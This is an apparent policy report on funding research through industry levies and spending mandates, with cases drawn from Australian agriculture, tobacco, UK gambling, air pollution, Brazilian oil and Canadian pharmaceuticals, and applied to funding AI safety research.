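The Productivity Commission made a similar complaint in its 2011 inquiry, *Rural Research and Development Corporations*. It liked the basic arrangement, because farmers who pay half the bill tend to keep money away from research of little practical use, and they adopt the results faster. But it thought the government was paying for too much research that farmers had sound financial reasons to fund themselves.

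The five imaginary firms from the beginning of the report would vote for a project that cost 10 and was worth 20 to them, with or without a subsidy. If the government pays half, the public spends 5 and gets no extra research. The firms would vote against a project that cost 10 and was worth only 5 to them, even if it was worth another 30 to the public. If the government pays slightly more than half, the firms gain from the project and the research happens. A rule that pays half of everything doesn't distinguish between the first project, where a subsidy is wasted, and the second, where it is good value. Frontier Economics, a consultancy, summarised the Commission's draft report as finding that public money had gone to the first kind of project at the expense of research with wider benefits.

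The Commission also noticed that the cap gives growers no reason to contribute more once they reach it. It proposed halving the cap over ten years and paying an extra 20 cents for each dollar that growers contributed above the new one. For the industry that produces A$2 billion a year, the government would pay:

| Growers contribute | Under the current rule | Under the Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
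| A$5 million | A$5 million | A$5 million |
| A$10 million | A$10 million | A$6 million |
| A$15 million | A$10 million | A$7 million |

The Commission wanted to spend some of the savings on a new body, Rural Research Australia, which only the government would fund. It would pay for broader research, such as work on land and water, while most of the existing corporations concentrated on their own industries' problems.

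On the day the report came out, the government refused to halve the cap. The Australian Government's *Preliminary response* (2011) cited strong support for the system during the inquiry and warned that a cut could jeopardise the partnership with industry. That support was poor evidence, because nearly everyone who receives a subsidy supports it, whether or not it produces additional research. The government also argued that more sustainable farming benefits the public. Some of the research does have that benefit, but this doesn't show that the government should pay half. The cap is still 0.5 percent, and Rural Research Australia is not among the 15 corporations.

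The Commission may have worried too much. ABARES estimates that private funding for farm research has grown by 4.2 percent a year since 2005–06, after inflation, compared with 1.4 percent for public funding. At those rates, private funding has more than doubled and public funding has risen by about 30 percent. If public money were simply replacing private money, you might expect private funding to have stagnated. But nobody knows how fast it would have grown if growers had been paying the full price.

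### Why the estimated returns are so high

AFDJ reports that the corporations claim a return of eight dollars for each dollar they invest. They are citing an ABARES estimate of A$7.82, which covers farm research in general. A farm representative quoted by Beef Central, a cattle industry news site, put the return at A$11. Australian Wool Innovation, one of the 15 corporations, estimates that it gained A$6.05 for each dollar it spent on training shearers and wool handlers, with net benefits of A$14.7 million.

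Those two numbers imply that the training cost about A$2.9 million, or roughly 0.2 percent of what the corporations spend in a year. The training also isn't research in the usual sense. Organisations publicise their successes, and the average return can be much lower. If ten projects cost A$1 million each, and one returns A$20 million, two break even and seven return nothing, the best project returns 20 to 1 but the whole programme returns 2.2 to 1. A classic estimate by the economist Zvi Griliches found a return of about 40 percent on public research into hybrid corn, which everyone already knew had worked.

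An estimate for the whole sector at least includes the failures, but it requires separating the effect of Australian research from everything else that raises output, such as better machinery and foreign discoveries. It also requires guessing what would have happened without the research. Suppose a corporation spends A$12.5 million on a wheat variety that earns growers an extra A$10 million a year for ten years. The return appears to be 8 to 1. But if a private breeder would have released something just as good three years later, the corporation should get credit for only three of those years, and the return falls to 2.4 to 1.

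That would still be a very good investment, and some of the research probably has been that good. Romer accepted estimates that research returns 30 to 50 percent to society on average, but he thought economists couldn't measure the return in any single industry well enough to decide where the money should go.

The recent cattle review reached a more modest conclusion than the corporations did. Its committee found that the levy had delivered value over 20 years but that several current programmes needed stronger justification (Nason 2026, *Has the $5/hd cattle levy delivered value?*). This is easier to believe than a single ratio for everything. The corporations' funding agreements also provide for independent performance reviews, but each corporation arranges its own (Department of Agriculture, *Research and development corporations*).

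### Romer's competing boards

Cattle producers who dislike how their levy is spent can do little about it quickly, because the money goes into fixed streams. In *Should cattle producers be able to redirect levy spending?*, Nason (2026) asked whether the industry should be able to move money between streams when a new problem appears, instead of waiting years for the next formal review.

Under Romer's proposal, an industry would have to convince the US commerce secretary that it had a genuine shared need before its firms could vote on a compulsory tax, which would be capped at about 2 percent of sales. Each firm could split its payment between boards and change the split every year. A widget maker that owed $2 million might give half to a board that funds university research and half to one that develops better widget-making machines.

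The tax would stop firms from free riding, since a firm could change boards but couldn't keep the money. Competition would stop boards from becoming complacent. If the university board kept funding the same circle of professors, firms could move their money to another board, and if none of the boards was any good, firms could repeal the tax at a scheduled vote. Boards couldn't lobby, could pay only for things open to the whole industry, and would have to make all their activities public.

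Romer's closest precedent was the American marketing order, which lets growers of a crop tax themselves if two-thirds of them agree, or if those who agree grow two-thirds of the crop. They usually vote again every six years. But the money goes to a single board, and much of it pays for advertising. Some growers have argued in court that this is speech they shouldn't have to fund.

Romer also meant the choice of boards to protect newcomers. In the early 1990s the steelworkers' union proposed a charge of $5 a ton on all steel to pay for pensions and health care at the big, old steel companies. This would have made small, efficient mills subsidise their competitors. Under Romer's rules a board couldn't have paid for pensions. If the big companies had pushed through a research tax that suited them, the small mills could have set up their own board and sent their money there.

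In the discussion printed with Romer's paper, Griliches pointed out that free riding could return through the choice of board. A small producer might reason that the big companies would pay for the important research anyway, and give its own share to a pet cause. His example was economics at the University of Chicago. The producer would still have to pay, but its money wouldn't help with the shared problem.

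Griliches also doubted that firms would vote for the tax. When every firm can use a discovery, competition pushes prices down and customers get most of the benefit. Australian farmers partly escape this because they export about 70 percent of their output by value, often at world prices they can do little to change. Michael Katz, another economist in the discussion, thought the government would have to interfere more than Romer expected, because someone has to decide which firms belong to the industry. A foreign government could also refund the tax to its own companies.

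Congress never passed the general law that Romer's boards needed, and it isn't clear why. My best guess is that nobody in particular wanted it.

The law would have had to pass before any industry had organised to use it, and Romer said the most common complaint about his idea was that few industries would do so. Legislators would also have had to authorise new taxes and then give up control of the money.

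### What growers have less reason to study

Romer's scheme depends on firms seeing a benefit to themselves. He wrote that nobody will even attempt it if they don't. This is a sensible safeguard against wasteful taxes, but it leaves out research that mainly protects other people. Grain growers will vote for a levy to fund research on raising yields, but they have much less reason to pay for a study that might lead a regulator to ban a pesticide they rely on.

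The Australian corporations do fund some research on harm to others. AFDJ reports that they had invested A$384 million in 320 projects on reducing emissions since 2022. If they spent that over three years, it was about a tenth of their budget. The cotton and grain corporations also helped build a network of more than 100 weather stations that warn growers when the air is likely to carry spray onto neighbouring land.

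These examples are only weak evidence against the simplest version of the argument. Spray that drifts can damage another grower's crop, so some of the victims are levy payers themselves. The weather stations help growers decide when to spray, not whether they should use the chemical. Lower emissions may help farmers keep foreign customers, and much of the research also aims to raise productivity. The government also pays for much of the work, and climate is one of its official priorities, so growers voting alone might have chosen to fund less of this research.

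### What AI developers would vote for

AI developers would probably vote for some research on reliability and security. They all lose customers if businesses decide that AI agents can't be trusted with their files, and they all need to stop thieves from copying their models. But the developer with the most reliable model can take its rivals' customers, so it might prefer to keep its methods secret and vote against a levy that would help the others catch up. Wheat growers don't have this reason to vote no, because a grower loses almost nothing when the farm next door gets a better harvest.

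Developers would most easily agree to fund research on failures that hurt all of them, whoever is at fault. If one company's model helped someone release a pathogen, governments would probably restrict every developer. Developers therefore have some interest in better tests for this danger, even though most of the benefit would go to the public. Their voluntary AI Safety Fund, at $10 million, suggests that this interest is real but limited.

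AI developers would have much less reason to vote for research that could delay a release or help someone sue them. This might include studies of whether chatbots make lonely people lonelier, whether the companies' own safety tests miss dangerous behaviour, or how an inspector could check that a developer had stopped a training run. Some developers might support such work anyway, out of conviction or because they expect to do well under strict rules, but a levy that depended on a vote would need enough of them to agree.

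The small number of developers would make the vote awkward. If approval required two-thirds of the industry's sales, a single company with slightly more than a third could block the levy, while two large ones could impose it on everyone else. Romer's choice of boards would also work badly, because each developer could set up its own board and be the only contributor. The levy would then amount to requiring each developer to fund research and publish it. Some of that research would be dangerous to publish, such as a study of exactly how a model could help make a pathogen.

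A government could match the developers' money to make them more willing to vote for research with public benefits. For the project that costs 10 and is worth 5 to the firms and 30 to the public, this would be a good use of taxpayers' money. But it would also subsidize some of the most valuable companies in the world, and they would have a strong incentive to spend the money on reliability research they were going to do anyway.

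The Commission's proposal for Rural Research Australia suggests a better division. Developers could vote on a levy for their shared technical problems, and the state could separately fund research on harm to other people, without giving developers a vote. The Commission expected taxpayers to pay for the second part, but a government could charge the developers instead. Some projects would be hard to classify. For example, a test that detects when a model is deceiving its users could help a developer fix the model and also give a regulator grounds to keep it off the market.

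## How has research been kept independent of the companies that pay for it?

American cigarette makers paid for research on smoking and health for more than forty years, although an industry would normally have little reason to vote for such research. The research did them little harm because they strongly influenced which questions scientists studied. California later taxed cigarettes and had its state university spend part of the money on research. Britain has recently done something similar with gambling. American vehicle makers help fund an institute that studies the health effects of exhaust fumes, and its best-known report supported the case for stricter limits on air pollution.

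### The cigarette makers' research council

In 1953 the presidents of five tobacco companies met to plan a joint response to public concern about smoking. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm, convinced them to support science rather than shun it. The following year they set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research (CTR). In a full-page newspaper advertisement, the companies promised to pay for objective research into every aspect of tobacco and health.

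The advertisement also said that the companies believed cigarettes were harmless. By then they had documented many cancer-causing substances in cigarette smoke, according to *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, a 2010 Department of Justice brief that summarises the findings of a nine-month federal trial. The brief comes from the side that won, but the companies' lawyer had told the appeal judges that the companies weren't challenging any of the findings of fact. In *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009), the D.C. Circuit upheld the fraud verdict against the manufacturers. It ordered CTR's dismissal from the case only because CTR no longer existed.

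CTR did pay for real science. Carl Seltzer, whose work it had supported, told the Los Angeles Times (1994) that it funded all kinds of research, including some that went against the companies' interests. He may have been right. But the companies could also benefit from honest research, as long as it didn't address whether smoking was harmful. Science's *Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate* (1996) reported that the industry was giving scientists tens of millions of dollars a year and had become a large and growing source of support for basic biomedical research. A company that funded a study of how cells divide could say that scientists were still working on the question, even though the study wouldn't help smokers decide whether to quit.

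In a 1972 memo, Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the cigarette companies' lobbying group, described a "holding strategy" that had served the industry for nearly twenty years. It involved creating doubt about the danger of smoking without quite denying it, and calling for objective research as the only way to settle the matter. Panzer also discussed a campaign to persuade people that other explanations for smokers' diseases were at least as likely, such as differences in heredity or stress between smokers and nonsmokers, or the effects of air pollution and viruses. SourceWatch, a wiki about corporate lobbying, reproduces a court's account of the memo.

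These were reasonable ideas to test in 1954. But whoever pays for research can distort the evidence by choosing which ideas get money, even if every study is accurate. Suppose a disease has five possible causes, and a company that sells one of them funds 20 studies on each of the other four. Anyone who reviews the literature will find 80 studies of the alternatives and perhaps 10 of the company's product.

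Company lawyers directed a separate set of CTR studies, known as special projects, and designed them to produce favourable results. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, the trial judge, Kessler (2006), classed these projects as joint research controlled by the companies' executives and lawyers. She found that lawyers told scientists what research they should and should not do, in a passage that Discover's *Seven Days to Go* reprints.

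Internal documents support her. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), a study of papers from Brown & Williamson and its parent company, found that scientific merit played little part in choosing projects. Guardino and Daynard, in *Tobacco industry lawyers as “disease vectors”*, found similar problems with research inside the companies, which often failed to study the safety of their products, or did so and kept the results from doctors and the public.

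Readers often couldn't tell who had paid. In 1980, opponents of a Californian ballot measure to restrict smoking quoted several scientists who dismissed the danger of secondhand smoke, but didn't mention that the scientists had received special project money from the tobacco industry. Brandt (2012) argues in *Inventing Conflicts of Interest* that the industry's whole strategy depended on giving academics conflicts of interest. A settlement with American states required the companies to dissolve the Council for Tobacco Research (CTR) in 1998, and Kessler's ruling barred them from recreating it, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*.

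### California's cigarette tax

In November 1988, Californians voted for Proposition 99, which added 25 cents to the tax on a packet of cigarettes and reserved 5 percent of the new revenue for research on tobacco-related disease. The University of California has run the research programme ever since. It asks outside scientists to judge the applications, and tobacco companies have no say in which ones are funded.

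The programme could therefore pay for the studies CTR had most reason to avoid, such as those on secondhand smoke, quitting and cigarette marketing. Its main opponents were politicians who wanted the money. In the mid-1990s the legislature took funds from the research and health education accounts to pay for medical care. Health groups sued, and in 1996 a state appeal court ruled against the legislature because voters had reserved the money for those purposes, a protection that the road funds in Ghana and Mali lacked.

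Another drawback of a cigarette tax is that it raises less money as people smoke less, so the programme will lose funding if its research helps people quit. California partly solved this in 2016, when voters raised the tax by $2 a packet and gave some of the new revenue to the programme.

Public control doesn't settle every argument about bias. The programme paid for part of a long study of Californians married to smokers, led by the epidemiologist James Enstrom, and then declined to keep funding it. The Center for Indoor Air Research, which tobacco companies funded, paid for him to finish it. Enstrom and his colleague Geoffrey Kabat reported in 2003 that they had found no significant link between secondhand smoke and death from lung cancer or heart disease. Critics replied that nearly everyone had breathed other people's smoke in the decades the study covered, so it was comparing exposed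 people with other exposed people. That is a strong criticism, but the state's decision still let Enstrom's supporters complain that it had dropped the study because the results were unwelcome.

### How much sponsorship changes the conclusions

*Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) provides the clearest evidence on tobacco. Barnes and Bero collected 106 reviews of research on secondhand smoke. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that secondhand smoke was harmless, compared with 10 of the other 75. Barnes and Bero found that the difference was not explained by the articles' quality, topic, date or whether they had been peer reviewed.

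More recent research on tobacco shows a similar pattern. Tobacco in Australia, a reference work on smoking and health, cites a 2017 review of papers in one toxicology journal. Of the papers with industry-affiliated authors, 76 percent had conclusions that served the industry's interests and none had unfavourable ones. The review covered only one journal, though, and tobacco is probably an extreme case.

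Medicine is a better guide to how an ordinary industry behaves. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The company-funded studies were about 27 percent more likely to report favourable results and 34 percent more likely to draw favourable conclusions. If 60 of 100 other studies drew favourable conclusions, you would expect about 80 of 100 company-funded studies to do so.

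Part of the gap may be harmless, since companies try to test the drugs most likely to work. But they can also compare a drug with a weak alternative, or give patients too little of the rival product. Sloppy work doesn't explain the gap, because company-funded studies did about as well as the others on the usual measures of quality, such as whether researchers randomized patients properly. Peer review is therefore a poor remedy, since a reviewer can check whether a trial answers its question but can't do much about trials that nobody ran.

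AI developers have the same opportunity. Suppose a developer pays for a study of whether its model helps people plan a biological attack. Researchers could choose volunteers who know too little biology to make progress even with help, find that the model made no difference, and report this truthfully. A study of volunteers with some laboratory training might have found a large effect.

### Gambling money by choice

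Until 2025, gambling companies' licences in Britain required them to contribute every year to organisations that researched, prevented or treated gambling harm, but each company chose the recipient and the amount. The regulator, the Gambling Commission, had no power to set the amount. The UK government concluded in its *Government response to the consultation on the structure, distribution and governance* (2024) that many companies weren't paying their fair share. The four largest supplied the vast majority of the donations.

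Most established gambling researchers had received money from GambleAware, a charity that depended largely on the industry's donations. The government reported a perception that the industry had too much influence over how the money was used, a weaker claim than that companies dictated results. But this perception can drive researchers away even if companies never interfere. John McAlaney, a psychologist at Bournemouth University, knew good behavioural scientists who avoided the subject because of the risk to their reputations.

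Campaigners thought the money had also affected the choice of topics. Will Prochaska, director of the Coalition to End Gambling Ads, complained in Times Higher Education's *Gambling research ‘at risk of going backwards’ despite new levy* (2025) that the industry had always been comfortable with studies of individuals with some existing condition or weakness, but less so with studies of advertising and addictive products. The focus he describes closely resembles the old argument that smokers fall ill because of their heredity. Prochaska was campaigning for the levy, so he isn't a neutral witness.

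The Gambling Act 2005 gave British ministers the power to impose a levy, but they didn't use it for twenty years. When American electric utilities were threatened with a tax, they raised $60 million within a year. British gambling companies faced a threat with no deadline and nobody in particular pushing it, and many gave very little.

### The levy of 2025

Since April 2025, anyone with a licence from the Gambling Commission has had to pay a percentage of their gross gambling yield, which is the money customers stake minus the winnings paid back to them. The National Lottery is exempt because it operates under separate rules. The main rates are:

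| Licensed activity | Share of gross gambling yield |
|---|---|
| Online gambling and gambling software | 1.1% |
| Casinos and betting shops | 0.5% |
| Bingo halls, adult gaming centres and racecourse bookmakers | 0.2% |
| Family arcades, pool betting and suppliers of gambling machines | 0.1% |

An online casino that takes £500 million in stakes and pays back £450 million has a yield of £50 million and owes a levy of £550,000. A physical casino with the same yield owes £250,000. The levy is charged on yield before staff and other costs are deducted, so even a company that loses money has to pay it.

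The government said it was charging online operators more because some online products have higher rates of problem gambling and because companies with premises have higher running costs. Public health groups objected that plenty of harmful gambling happens in betting shops too. New Zealand links payment to harm more closely. Its formula raises a sector's payment when more people seek help for gambling in that sector.

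The British government originally proposed a separate category for the four biggest operators. The companies argued that this would punish them for having volunteered more money in the past, and the government dropped the idea. It was right to, because companies would be less willing to donate if they expected donating to raise their tax bill later.

The rates were supposed to raise £90 million to £100 million a year. They raised just under £120 million in the first year, according to the UK government's *Statutory gambling levy*. The target was fairly rough because ministers didn't know enough about gambling harm to calculate what was needed, so they based it on what similar services cost in other areas of health. Some of the research will presumably try to work that out, and the government plans to review the levy by 2030.

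Half of the money goes to treatment through the National Health Service and the Scottish and Welsh governments, 30 percent to prevention, and 20 percent to research. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that distributes much of Britain's research funding, receives most of the research money, and the Gambling Commission gets a small part. Research received £22.1 million in 2025–26, according to UKRI's *UK’s largest independent gambling harms research centre launches*. A fifth of £120 million is £24 million, so officials may have set the budget before they knew how much the levy would raise.

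The regulations that created the levy don't set how the money should be split. Ministers decide how to distribute it, with the Treasury's approval, so a future government could cut the research share without asking parliament to change the rates. The Italian levy on drug promotion has much the same weakness.

### Whether the industry could come back as a partner

In June 2025, UKRI invited applications to run a research centre costing up to £10 million. UKRI said partnerships with organisations outside universities, including industry, were essential. Prochaska said the gambling industry could have written the research themes and the first version of the rules on conflicts of interest. Some academics also thought the themes focused too much on individual gamblers.

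UKRI had changed the call seven times by late August. It explained that "industry" meant any business, and that the call didn't require anyone to work with gambling companies. The amended rules bar companies that pay the levy from receiving research money, and restrict them from contributing to projects. UKRI also expects researchers not to take money from those companies while holding a grant from the programme.

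An exception allows contact with a company for research that can't be done otherwise, such as a study that needs the company's betting records. UKRI has to approve the contact in advance, and the company can't fund the work directly or put its name on the paper. Researchers must disclose the contact, set up safeguards against undue influence and show that the public benefit clearly outweighs the risks.

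This is a sensible compromise, because gambling companies hold the best records of how people gamble. A researcher who refuses all contact with them may have to rely on surveys, in which people often understate how much they have lost. But a company that can decide whether to share its records can still influence which questions get studied. It could share them for a study of which customers get into trouble, but withhold them from one on whether its messages encouraged those customers to keep playing. Prochaska accepted that the new wording was better, but thought it still left room for organisations funded by gambling money.

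Some academics wanted to go further and bar anyone whom GambleAware had funded in the previous three years. Rebecca Cassidy, an anthropologist at Goldsmiths who had called for a levy in 2014, thought five years was generally good practice. McAlaney replied that this would exclude nearly every established gambling researcher in Britain. AI safety has a similar problem because many of its researchers have worked for the developers or taken their money. A five-year ban would protect an AI fund from the developers' influence but leave it with few experienced researchers to fund.

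UKRI's choices since then suggest that the worst fears were exaggerated. Its listed projects include reviews of sports sponsorship, limits on gambling marketing, and evidence on how commercial practices cause harm, though others, on sleep, neurodivergence and hormonal changes, look more like the old focus on the individual. The new centre opened in May 2026 under Heather Wardle of the University of Glasgow. It describes itself as Britain's first gambling research centre free from industry involvement, but it is too early to tell whether it will publish embarrassing findings.

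### What the change did to charities

The levy hurt some of the organisations that had been doing the work. GambleAware announced that it would close in 2026 because public bodies were taking over its role. Charities that treat gamblers can still get money, but they now depend on the health service and the Scottish and Welsh governments choosing to pay for their services. Charities could join an application for the new research centre but couldn't lead one.

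The move to a levy also risked leaving a gap in funding. The government told companies to keep donating until the levy began in April 2025, but the first payments weren't due until October. Organisations that relied on the donations had to cover up to six months from reserves or earlier donations. The government recognised this risk and asked the health service and charities to keep working together, because a treatment service that closes for lack of money may be hard to reopen. A country replacing voluntary funding of AI safety research with a levy would do better to collect the first year's payments before the donations stop.

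### An institute with two paymasters

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) in Boston has studied air pollution since 1980 and isn't funded by a levy. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) pays about half of its core costs, and vehicle makers pay the rest. The two sides created HEI because neither trusted the other's science. The Clean Air Act had required manufacturers to show that new devices for cleaning exhaust wouldn't create unreasonable risks. The EPA would have seen the manufacturers' own studies as self-serving, and the manufacturers feared that the agency would look for evidence to justify rules it already wanted.

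Nobody from the EPA or the companies sits on HEI's board. Its first chairman was Archibald Cox, the former Watergate special prosecutor. Two committees of scientists work under the board. The research committee decides what to study, invites proposals and supervises the projects. When a project ends, the review committee examines the results and writes a commentary on their strengths and weaknesses. Its members had no part in choosing the project, so they have no reason to defend it. HEI then publishes the researchers' report and the commentary together, whatever the findings.

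A committee that has picked a study and spent $2 million on it will probably want to believe the money was well spent, even if its members are outsiders. The review committee addresses this problem. At CTR, by contrast, the people who hoped for a particular answer could pick the study and then publicise it. HEI also doesn't recommend policies, which makes it easier for both sides to keep paying but leaves someone else to work out what a regulator should do about the findings.

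HEI's most important test came from a study it hadn't commissioned. *An Association between Air Pollution and Mortality in Six U.S. Cities* (Dockery et al., 1993) followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years. After adjusting for smoking, weight and other differences, it found that people in the most polluted city, Steubenville, Ohio, died at a rate 26 percent higher than people in the cleanest, Portage, Wisconsin. The EPA relied heavily on this study and a larger one when it proposed the first limits on very fine particles in the air.

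Those limits would cost industry a lot of money. Companies and members of Congress demanded the raw data, but the Harvard researchers had promised to keep participants' medical details confidential. If the researchers refused, opponents could say that nobody had checked the study. If they handed over the data, participants might be identified, and industry consultants could keep trying different calculations until the effect disappeared.

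Harvard asked HEI to organise an independent check. HEI chose a team led by Daniel Krewski, a statistician at the University of Ottawa, and a panel of experts oversaw the work. Krewski's team received the confidential records and compared samples of the data with the original questionnaires and death certificates. They found a mistake that had left out about 1 percent of the participants' follow-up time. After correcting it, they estimated that the death rate in Steubenville was 28 percent higher, rather than 26 percent.

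The team then checked whether the result held up under different ways of accounting for smoking, exposure to dust and fumes at work, and people moving between cities. The link between pollution and death remained, although it was stronger among people with less education, which nobody could fully explain. In the larger study, sulphur dioxide also seemed to matter, so fine particles might not have accounted for the whole link. HEI published the findings in 2000, with a commentary on the remaining doubts.

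Vehicle makers had helped pay for a report that strengthened the case against them. That is better evidence of independence than any rule about who sits on the board, because the sponsors had a large sum at stake and a famous study to attack. Even so, some members of Congress complained for years afterward that the EPA was relying on secret data, because the public still couldn't see it.

### The safeguards that recur

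The schemes that worked best have some combination of compulsory and predictable payments, no role for the payers in choosing research, outside access to data and a duty to publish. Compulsory payment matters because a company that can stop giving can influence research even without a vote on what gets funded. A researcher who hopes for another grant next year has a reason to avoid upsetting the donor, even if the donor never complains. A levy removes that reason if the rate is fixed in advance.

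HEI shows that voluntary payment can work, but its circumstances are unusual. The companies need research that their regulator will believe, and the regulator pays for half of it. If either left, the institute would be in serious trouble, so both have some power over it. Compulsory payment doesn't guarantee predictable research either. Italy suspended its calls for drug trials while companies went on paying, and California needed a court to get its money back.

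The most important safeguard is probably to bar the companies that pay from choosing research topics as well as individual grants. Companies can influence even a programme that taxpayers fund. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* found that a federal programme on tooth decay, launched in 1971, incorporated 78 percent of a sugar industry report into its first call for research. The National Cancer Institute, a federal agency, invited tobacco companies onto a committee that planned research into safer cigarettes. Officials thought that the companies knew more about cigarettes and would have to make any new product. Both assumptions were reasonable, and somebody will make the same ones about AI developers. A fund could ask developers for technical advice in public without letting them help decide what to study.

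Independent selection is much less useful if researchers can't see the evidence. The British levy makes gambling companies pay but doesn't itself make them share their records. AI researchers would need more than records, since many safety tests require access to a model before its release or to versions without the usual restrictions. If developers could refuse that access, they could block an inconvenient study even if they had no say over the fund. Open data would be the simplest answer. Where that isn't possible, qualified outsiders could see everything under confidentiality rules and publish their conclusions, as in the Six Cities check.

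A duty to publish protects against companies withholding results they dislike, as tobacco companies did for decades. The Italian contracts include this duty, and HEI goes further by adding an independent judgement of each study. For AI research, the duty would need an exception for instructions for causing harm, but the exception should cover only the dangerous details. If developers could decide for themselves which results were too dangerous to publish, they could use the exception to hide embarrassing ones.

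## What happens when companies must spend the money themselves?

Under a spending mandate, the company that owes the money also chooses the research, so the main safeguard of the British gambling levy is lost. A government might still prefer a mandate, since it doesn't have to set up a fund and the companies already have laboratories. Since 1998, Brazil has required oil companies to spend about 1 percent of the revenue from their best fields on research. The requirement has paid for a lot of research, but the regulator has checked the receipts much more carefully than the results. Canadian drug makers promised in 1987 to spend 10 percent of their sales on research, and now spend about 4 percent.

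### Brazil's 1 percent

Oil extraction is a state monopoly in Brazil, so a company needs a government contract to do it, and the research duty is a clause in that contract. ANP (2025), a technical note by the country's oil regulator, describes the duty as something companies owe in return for using up a nonrenewable resource. Most contracts set it at 1 percent of gross revenue, and one type sets it at 0.5 percent. Under the oldest type, the duty applies only to fields productive enough to owe the government an extra charge called "special participation".

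A field that earned R$10 billion would owe R$100 million of research. Under contracts from the first ten bidding rounds, at least R$50 million must go to universities and research institutes that the regulator has accredited, and the company can spend the rest in its own laboratories. Newer contracts require R$30 million to R$40 million for accredited institutions and the same for Brazilian companies, and let the oil company decide where to spend the rest. ANP's *Manual Orientativo* (2025) gives companies until 30 June of the following year to spend the money, all of it on projects in Brazil. Laboratory equipment they buy for an accredited institution generally belongs to the institution, which can use it to work for their competitors.

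Twelve companies owed R$4.2 billion in 2024, or nearly $800 million, according to ANP's *Relatório Anual de Tecnologia e Meio Ambiente 2024* (2024). The total since 1998 is R$34.4 billion. Petrobras, which the Brazilian government controls, owed 79 percent of that, so the state has largely been imposing the mandate on its own company. Private AI developers might be less cooperative.

The amount varies a lot from year to year. It was R$1.5 billion in 2020 and R$4.4 billion in 2022 (Moura 2025, *Cláusula que transforma*). One field, Tupi, accounted for nearly 30 percent of the 2024 total, while another, Peregrino, created no obligation from 2020 until late 2024. Companies can smooth this out a little by planning ahead. In 2024 they submitted 758 new projects with a combined budget of R$13.98 billion, more than three years' worth of obligations.

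Brazilian electricity companies have had a similar duty since 2000, generally set at 1 percent of net operating revenue. It is partly a levy, because some of the money goes to public funds.

The oil regulator has no legal power to fund research itself, but the government can influence which topics companies fund. TB Petroleum's *Improvement of the rules for investments in RD&I is debated* reported that in 2021 the government told the oil and electricity regulators to favour topics such as hydrogen, biofuels, energy storage and digital transformation. Oil companies seem to have responded. The value of new projects on environmental protection, energy efficiency and the shift away from fossil fuels rose from R$265 million in 2020 to R$1.88 billion in 2024. The companies' total obligation nearly tripled over the same period, so some of the increase would probably have happened anyway. Companies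 may also have learned to describe the same work in greener terms.

A mandate can also divide the money into amounts too small to be useful. Five firms that each pay a levy of 2 can fund a project that costs 10, but if each has to spend 2 on its own research, none of them can afford it. Brazil allows oil companies to pool their money, and in 2024 eight of them agreed to put R$28 million into a programme for start-ups working on problems the companies share. That was less than 1 percent of what the industry owed that year, though companies can also sponsor ordinary projects together.

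### What Brazil got for the money

In *The RD&I Clause in the Oil and Natural Gas Industry* (2024), the oil industry's own association, IBP, credits the mandate with helping to pay for supercomputers, the training of thousands of specialists and Sirius, a particle accelerator that scientists use to examine materials. It also lists a Petrobras system that separates gas on the seabed and pumps it back into the reservoir.

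The accelerator is better evidence than the seabed system that the mandate leads companies to fund research they wouldn't otherwise fund. The seabed system raises production and lowers costs, so Petrobras had good reason to develop it anyway. An oil company would be much less likely to help build an accelerator for the country's scientists without a mandate. IBP also warns against changing the rules, perhaps because oil companies don't find the duty very burdensome, or because they worry that a change would take the choice of projects away from them.

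There is little evidence beyond individual examples because the regulator didn't measure the results. In a 2025 note, it admitted that its inspectors had concentrated on accounts, built up a large backlog and not analysed what the projects had achieved. An internal audit in 2016 had recommended improvements. A second, completed in 2023, found that the agency hadn't made them and that the situation had worsened, because without a proper computer system it couldn't produce basic statistics.

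Brazil's federal audit court reached similar conclusions. It found that the programme had no clear medium- or long-term goals and gave relatively little work to the Brazilian suppliers it was meant to develop. It also found that the inspections discouraged innovation, presumably because companies were judged on their receipts rather than their findings, and an ambitious project that changes direction halfway through is harder to document.

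In 2024 the regulator carried out two pilot audits, one of management and one of technology, based on what it had learned from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The following year, 27 years after the mandate began, it started revising the rules so that inspectors would judge the quality of projects as well as the accounts.

### Canada's 10 percent

When Canada strengthened drug patents in 1987, the association of brand-name manufacturers made a public commitment in return. Its members would raise their annual research spending to 10 percent of sales by 1996, as PharmaTimes' *Pharma’s “nine-year broken pledge to Canada”* recounts. The same patent law created the Patented Medicine Prices Review Board (PMPRB), which has published the industry's research spending ever since. PMPRB's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) gives the ratio for all the companies that report to it:

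| Year | Research spending as a share of sales |
|---|---|
| 1988 | 6.1% |
| 1993 | 10.6% |
| 1995 | 11.7% |
| 2002 | 9.9% |
| 2010 | 6.9% |
| 2022 | 3.1% |
| 2024 | 4.1% |

Some of these companies never belonged to the association, but its members' spending fell in much the same way. They spent 9.1 percent in 2003, the first year they missed the target after a decade of meeting it, according to LifeHealthPro's *Brand-name drug firms still not abiding by R&D promise*. PMPRB's *Annual Report 2021* (2022) puts them at 3.5 percent, almost the same as the whole industry. In 2024, 46 percent of companies reported no research spending in Canada.

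Research spending rose from C$992 million in 2011 to C$1.29 billion in 2024, before adjusting for inflation, but sales grew much faster. Ten percent of 2024 sales would have been about C$3.2 billion. AI developers' revenue is growing far faster than drug sales did, so a developer's safety spending could rise every year and still shrink as a share of revenue.

Nobody had the power to enforce the Canadian pledge. The PMPRB can order a company to cut an excessive price, but its only job on research is to collect and publish spending figures. It can order a company to report those figures, but not to spend more. Parliament had also strengthened the patents without making them conditional on the companies' research, so the companies risked little by falling short.

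The pledge was also poorly designed. It set a date for reaching 10 percent but apparently didn't say how long the companies had to stay there. They reached 10 percent by 1993, three years early, and could reasonably claim to have kept their word. According to Research Money's *Pharmaceutical R&D spending continues downward trend*, the association's president, Russell Williams, later said the ratio had averaged more than 10 percent between 1989 and 2006. He was probably right, since the average for all companies over those years was almost exactly 10 percent. But by 2006 the ratio had fallen to 8.1 percent.

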